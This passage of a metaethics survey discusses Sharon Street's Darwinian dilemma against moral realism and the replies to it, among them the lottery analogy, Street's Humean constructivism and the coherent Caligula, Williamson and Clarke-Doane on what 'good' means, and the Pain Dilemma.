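Street compares Dworkin's appeal to luck to insisting that you have won the New York Lottery when all you know is that you bought a ticket. Countless systems of value are internally consistent, including ones that put counting blades of grass or clasping one's hands above everything else. A realist thinks that most of these systems are false and that causes could have led us to accept a false one. Street says that without an independent reason to think our system is true, the realist should conclude that it is probably false.

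According to the blog post, Dworkin brought up the lottery first. He argues that someone who hears that her numbers have come up shouldn't doubt that she has won merely because it was unlikely, and that she doesn't need a deeper explanation of why she was the one who won. Street replies that this woman has heard the result, whereas in the moral case nobody has announced the winning numbers. Dworkin can say that our moral judgements support one another, but so do the judgements in many of the rival systems.

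Chappell objects that Street has no right to assume anything like equal odds. We think each lottery ticket has the same tiny chance because we know a random process picks the winner, but no random process decided what is valuable. Chappell thinks it is overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, and he sees nothing in Street's argument to change his mind. He also distinguishes two kinds of luck. If your way of thinking gets the right answer only by luck, you shouldn't trust it. But if you were lucky to acquire a good way of thinking, as you are if you narrowly escaped being raised by a cult, Chappell thinks you should be relieved.

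Gerald Hull, in *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism*, disputes the odds in another way. He argues that although there are countless ways to be wrong about value, countless systems also give proper weight to other people's interests. He suggests that a realist need only ask whether such concern for others is basically right or basically wrong, which makes the odds fifty-fifty. This can't be correct as it stands, because the same reasoning would give every lottery ticket an even chance of winning. But it shows that we can't get the odds just by counting possibilities. Street partly concedes this in a footnote to the draft, where she allows that there may be infinitely many true systems as well as false ones. She says the real problem for realists is that they have to think about their values in this way at all.

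I don't think that footnote is enough to rescue the claim that we have *probably* lost.

Without some way of assigning odds, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that realists need to give a reason to think our values are among the true ones. Chappell's confidence that pain is bad isn't such a reason, since a creature with the opposite values could be just as confident.

### Which value systems count?

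Hopster thinks the outcome depends on which alternatives we compare our values with. Street counts every imaginable value system, because realists say that the grass-counters would be mistaken if they existed. Hopster thinks this is reasonable if a realist denies any relation between selection and the truth, since such a realist seems to have no grounds for ruling any system out. Other realists may be able to rule some out, and Hopster discusses three attempts.

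FitzPatrick argues that some of Street's examples aren't intelligible as values, because it is hard to understand what someone could mean by saying that clasping one's hands matters more than saving a drowning child. Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that basic moral truths are conceptual truths for beings like us, so anyone who denies them has failed to grasp the concepts. Micah Lott, a naturalist, ties human values to what human beings are like, which excludes value systems that no human could take seriously when deciding how to live.

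Hopster responds that a realist can't just declare the strange systems irrelevant. The realist's theory has to explain why they are irrelevant, and why causes led us to one of the few systems that remain. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, for instance, still have to explain why we ended up with the right moral concepts. Hopster thinks Lott's proposal does better because it connects the truths about our good with the kind of creature that evolution made us. He concludes that the puzzle is a serious difficulty for some realists, including Enoch, but not for realism in general.

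### Dworkin's choice

Dworkin thinks in the end we have to ask which of our beliefs we find hardest to give up. He imagines that we must reject one of two propositions. The first is that humans have a special, fallible capacity for moral judgement, which may be unconnected to our other intellectual powers. The second is that there is no moral objection to exterminating an ethnic group, enslaving a race or torturing a child for fun. He would much rather accept the special capacity than give up his objection to torture.

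Street accepts this way of deciding but thinks Dworkin has described the options wrongly. In the draft that Hull quotes, she says the real choice is between believing that we are probably hopeless at recognising what is valuable and believing that some conceivable agents have reason to do these terrible things. She thinks the second option is less shocking than it sounds, because hardly any real people have such reasons, and if we met someone who did, the rest of us would have every reason to lock him up. She would rather accept the second option than conclude that she has no idea what is worth doing. So she thinks our moral convictions, which Dworkin used to defend realism, count in favour of antirealism.

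Street's version of the choice is only as strong as the lottery argument. If realism implied that we are hopeless at ethics, realism would be hard to keep. Hull denies that it implies this, and he finds it much easier to accept that we can't prove our moral convictions than that a torturer might have no reason to stop. A realist who merely can't explain her moral knowledge faces a choice much closer to Dworkin's than to Street's.

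### Does the argument undermine everything?

Berker and the philosopher Katia Vavova argue that nobody could meet Street's demand for independent support, in ethics or anywhere else. We think our eyes are reliable partly because creatures that couldn't see predators tended to be eaten. But biologists learned about predators and evolution by using their eyes. If we may not rely on any perceptual judgement until we have shown that perception is reliable, we will never show it. So if begging the question is fatal to realism about value, it seems to be fatal to our beliefs about the physical world too.

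Street's best answer is that some circular defences are better than others. She calls the defence of perception only "ultimately question-begging". It relies on perception in the end, but it also explains how physical objects affect us and why it helped our ancestors to be right about them. The defence could also have failed, since science might have shown that our senses were useless, and it does show that they mislead us in particular conditions. Enoch's explanation, by contrast, starts from the assumption that survival is good and doesn't explain how anyone could find that out.

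In this reply, Street says she is asking only for some account of how we know evaluative truths, of whatever kind suits the subject. It doesn't have to show that those truths have causes or effects. She says non-naturalists have "so far utterly failed" to provide one. Hopster agrees that third-factor explanations look ad hoc without such an account, but he complains that she assumes this failure rather than examining what realists have proposed. Dworkin proposed that we test our convictions against one another until they fit together. Street objects that the grass-counters could do the same, so a realist who wants to answer her has to say what we have that they lack.

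## Street's constructivism, and whether value depends on our attitudes

On Street's own view, we are in no better position than the grass-counters. If their values really do fit together, they have reason to count grass, just as we have reason to do other things. Many realists find this hard to accept, but the view gives Street a simple explanation of why evolution pushed us towards so many true judgements about value.

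### Attitudes come first

Breaking your bones is bad, and evolutionary theory predicts that we would think so. On the tracking account, selection helped us notice a fact that was already there. On Street's view, the attitude comes before the value. Selection led our ancestors to take broken bones to be bad, because those who did so left more descendants, and we inherited the attitude. Broken bones are bad for us because this attitude survives when we examine it in light of our other values. Street can leave the origins of our attitudes to scientists and accept the adaptive link account if it turns out to be the best explanation.

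On Street's constructivist view, nothing was valuable before life began. Then some creatures began to value things, and those that valued what helped them survive tended to survive. Street still thinks that people can come to value something because they recognise its value, but that value ultimately depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things.

This leaves room for mistakes, as Street's example of prejudice against an out-group shows. Suppose a landlord turns away a family because they are foreigners, and thinks this is a good reason. Selection may well have given him the tendency behind this judgement. But he also thinks landlords should care only about whether tenants pay the rent and look after the flat, and he was furious when a landlord abroad once refused him because of his nationality. If he thought it through, he would see that he couldn't keep all these judgements, and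 he would give up the prejudice. So the fact that the family was foreign was no reason for him to turn them away. Another landlord, whose values all supported the prejudice, would not be mistaken about his reasons.

### Humean and Kantian constructivism

In 2008 Street defined constructivism more exactly, in a definition Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. Something is a reason for a person to act, on this definition, if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Its being a reason consists in that judgement's withstanding scrutiny.

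On Street's view, scrutinising our judgements doesn't require an independent standard of good reasoning, because some standards are part of what it is to make a judgement about reasons at all. Sankaran (2014) sets out this answer in *Two Essays on Constructivism*. Suppose a woman says she has conclusive reason to catch the noon train and knows she can catch it only by leaving now, yet says she has no reason at all to leave. Street would say that she hasn't really judged that she has conclusive reason to catch the train. If she didn't know that she had to leave now, she could sincerely make that judgement, and she would then have a reason to leave without knowing it.

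Sometimes a person's judgements conflict. In an example of Street's that Berker discusses, Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. Unknown to her, the chilli contains peanuts, and she has a fatal allergy to them. Street thinks that the judgement that is more deeply Beth's takes priority. How deeply a judgement is hers depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other values, so Beth presumably has conclusive reason not to eat the chilli. Berker objects that Street doesn't say how to combine strength and centrality. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises the related problem that constructivists may have to say that someone with conflicting judgements has no reason to choose any of her options.

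Street calls her view Humean constructivism, after David Hume. It holds that no conclusion about what to value follows from every possible evaluative standpoint. On this view, people have similar reasons only because they happen to start from similar values and live in similar circumstances. Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian constructivist, agrees that people's reasons depend on their own standpoints, but thinks that certain moral judgements are true from every standpoint. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that, for Kantians, moral obligations come from our nature as rational agents and bind all rational beings.

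### The ideally coherent Caligula

The difference matters most for an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who values torturing people for fun above everything else. He has all the facts right, none of his other values conflicts with torture, and no amount of reflection would change his mind. Korsgaard has to say such a person is impossible, because he would be committed to valuing his victims whether he realised it or not. Realists can say he is possible but wrong about what he has reason to do. Street thinks he is possible and has conclusive reason to torture people.

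She defended this conclusion in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". The title refers to a man Parfit imagined, who cares about his own pleasures and pains except those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Street fills in the details of such a life. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that if the man starts to care about his pain at midnight, he is effectively at war with himself, since his earlier selves will plot to make his Tuesday self suffer. A coherent version of him would be much less like us than Parfit's short description suggests. Street thinks that once we imagine coherent eccentrics properly, we can more easily believe that they have the strange reasons they think they have.

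This works better for the man with the odd attitude to Tuesdays than for Caligula. We might hesitate to call a sufficiently alien Caligula irrational, but the people he tortured would suffer just as much. Street can say that the rest of us have every reason to stop him, but not that he has a reason to stop. Anyone who accepts her view and thinks that blaming a torturer implies he had a reason to stop would have to give up blaming this Caligula.

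Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, thinks Humean constructivism fits ordinary moral thought better than this suggests. He cites experiments that ask people whether at least one side in a moral disagreement must be mistaken. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, people who regarded early abortion as a moral issue treated it as objective in this sense only 15% of the time. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60% and 85%. Hopster concludes that ordinary morality is committed to objectivity only in degrees. He thinks a constructivist can provide this by treating a moral judgement as objective if its truth doesn't vary from one standpoint to another. But torturing people for fun, the example that causes Street the most trouble, is surely closer to the bank robbery than to abortion, so people probably expect a great deal of objectivity there.

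Street has doubted whether her Humean view makes morality objective enough. In later work on attachment and loss, she looks for more objectivity in a problem all humans share, which is that we will eventually lose everyone and everything we love. She suggests that the solution to this problem might support moral rules that hold for everyone, whatever their other values.

### Two communities and the word "good"

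Value naturalists can answer the dilemma by saying that goodness is a natural property, so selection could have made us able to detect it, just as it made us able to detect predators.

Street replies by imagining that we and another community both use the word "good". Suppose our attitudes lead us to use it for whatever relieves suffering, and theirs lead them to use it for whatever brings honour to the clan. Some naturalists would say that each community's attitudes fix what its word refers to. If so, both communities are right about what they call good, because they mean different things by the word. Street counts this view as antirealist because it allows no standard, independent of everyone's attitudes, that makes our sense of the word better than theirs.

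To be a realist in Street's sense, a naturalist has to say that the two communities can mean the same thing by "good" and disagree about which natural property it is. Street asks how we could know which property is the right one. Naturalists such as Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink think we should work it out through moral theory, starting from the judgements we are surest of. For example, we are sure that Hitler was depraved, so we ask what about his psychology made him so. But selection has heavily influenced these starting judgements, so the dilemma returns. If its influence had nothing to do with which property goodness is, we may easily have picked the wrong one. If selection favoured people who could identify the right one, the realist needs another tracking account. Street thinks it is even harder to see how knowing such an esoteric fact could have helped anyone to reproduce.

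A naturalist might answer that our ancestors needed only to detect the property, just as people found water for thousands of years without knowing that it was H2O. This could explain why we are good at noticing what relieves suffering, but not why that property, rather than the one the other community notices, is goodness.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks Street is wrong to count the first kind of naturalist as an antirealist. In a reply restated in *Good as Usual* (2025), he asks why the two communities couldn't both be stating mind-independent truths about value. Britons once used "billion" to mean a million million, while Americans used it to mean a thousand million, so they could give different answers to how many billion stars there are and both be right, even though the number of stars didn't depend on what either of them meant. Williamson adds that the communities could still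 disagree about which of their words marks the more natural distinction, roughly the one that better matches real divisions in the world.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts this reply but thinks it doesn't address the most important problem, which is what to do. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. The other community has a similar word, which Clarke-Doane writes as "ought-twin", and we ought-twin not to kill that person. Even if we knew every fact about both properties, we would still have to decide whether to do what we ought to do or what we ought-twin to do. It doesn't help to add that we really ought to do what we ought, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin.

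Clarke-Doane doesn't think it would help if our distinction were the more natural one. He borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and the foods one community likes all happen to contain the same chemical element. That community's word might pick out a more natural property, but this wouldn't show that the community had better taste.

One could reply that someone who knows what she ought to do, all things considered, has no further question to ask. Clarke-Doane answers that if this knowledge settles the matter by leading her to form an intention, then the intention is what settles it. He thinks the only people who avoid his problem are non-cognitivists who treat a judgement about what one ought to do as a practical commitment rather than a belief in a fact.

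Constructivists therefore face the problem too. If, according to constructivism, facts about what follows from my standpoint are facts about my reasons, I can ask why I should act on those facts instead of facts about what follows from Caligula's standpoint. Street might naturally reply that I already have my standpoint and have to answer the question from within it. But this reply depends on my being committed to certain values, and knowing that I am committed to them wouldn't be enough.

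### The Pain Dilemma

Pain is perhaps the most tempting example of something that is bad whatever anyone thinks. Street considers only whether a person's pain gives that person a reason to stop it. She thinks this is the realists' strongest case, so if they fail here, they will also fail to show that one person's pain gives other people a reason to stop it. In her Pain Dilemma, she asks whether a sensation can be a pain if the creature feeling it has nothing against it.

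Suppose the realist says that a sensation can be bad whether or not the person feeling it dislikes it. Street describes a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation in it, as most of us enjoy a massage. The realist has to say that the sensation still gives him a reason to make it stop. Street finds this implausible. The patient should let his leg heal because he needs to walk, but losing a sensation he enjoys seems, if anything, to be a small reason against healing. A realist who disagrees also faces the Darwinian dilemma again, since she has to explain why nearly everyone dislikes the sensations that are independently bad. We can explain the dislike without assuming that the sensations are bad, because animals that enjoyed breaking their bones would have left few descendants.

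If the realist instead accepts Street's definition, a sensation is a pain only if the creature feeling it is unreflectively against it. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them. On this definition, they are no longer in pain. But the definition also makes the badness of pain depend on an evaluative attitude, as Street wants.

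Skarsaune's complaint that Street conflates several reactions applies here. If the reaction is something like a belief that the sensation is bad, then animals that can't think in concepts can't feel pain, which is absurd. If it is only dislike, realists never meant to deny that value can depend on it. Nagel wrote that we involuntarily desire physical pleasure and are averse to physical pain, yet he treated the badness of pain as a leading example of objective value. Parfit thought that our disliking a sensation is part of what makes it painful.

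Skarsaune seems to be right about these realists, although the Parfit passage he quotes was written after Street's paper came out. Berker adds that if pleasure and pain consist of evaluative attitudes, Street's argument affects almost no naturalists, because very few of them think that value depends on anything other than states such as desire, pleasure and pain. Street and the realists still disagree about the principle that someone has a reason to stop a sensation she dislikes. Realists think it would hold even for a person whose other values all supported ignoring her pain.

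### Does constructivism face the same challenge?

Constructivism also depends on the principle that a person's reasons are determined by what follows from her own evaluative standpoint. If realists must explain how they could know their principles, it seems Street must explain how she knows this one.

Street considers this objection in a note to the 2006 paper. She replies that she doesn't need to rely on any judgements about what we have reason to do. To show this, she imagines an alien investigator that understands what reasons are but has completely different values from ours. The alien could still consider the Darwinian dilemma and conclude that value depends on attitudes, so selection's influence on human values doesn't undermine the conclusion.

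Berker doesn't think this is enough. Street has said elsewhere that constructivism follows from every possible set of values. But this would support constructivism only if what follows from someone's values determines her reasons, which is the point at issue. He also thinks she relies on judgements that the alien might not share, including the judgement that the patient on the miracle drug has no reason to stop the sensation in his leg. The alien might be more certain that a coherent Caligula has no conclusive reason to torture people than of anything else about reasons. The alien could then understand the whole argument and reasonably reject antirealism.

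Berker finds a similar gap in Street's case for the Humean version. Suppose Anna thinks that Ben has conclusive reason to become a doctor, and medical school is the only way to become one. Anna's judgement implies that Ben has a reason to go, but it obviously doesn't follow that he has one. Street thinks it does follow when people make such judgements about themselves. Berker replies that this is a substantive claim about reasons, which needs an argument just as much as Enoch's claim that survival is good. Berker thinks that if Enoch's third-factor explanation begs the question, Street's does too.

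Even if the principle is true, it explains less than Street needs. Setting conflicts aside, Anna's judgements about her own reasons tend to be true because they help to make themselves true, but this doesn't hold for her judgements about Ben's reasons, which depend on his standpoint. If evolution gave them similar values, she might be able to judge his reasons by her own, but Berker answers that people disagree too much for this to work, and that it couldn't explain how we know about the reasons of creatures with a different history, including the imaginary ones in Street's arguments. Anna could instead find out what Ben values and use the constructivist principle to work out his reasons. But a realist who knew that pain is bad could similarly work out Ben's reasons by finding out what hurts him.

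In 2009 Street extended her argument to reasons for belief, concluding that these also depend on a person's standpoint. Guardo argues that this conflicts with her claim that constructivism follows from every standpoint. Street rejects the tracking account because it is a worse scientific explanation, but someone with unusual enough standards might have no reason to prefer simpler or clearer hypotheses. Her argument would then give that person no reason to abandon realism. Guardo doesn't think this matters much, because actual realists accept the usual scientific standards. But some realists may be in the same position as Berker's alien. Dworkin seems to be, since he would give up almost any other belief before his objection to torture.
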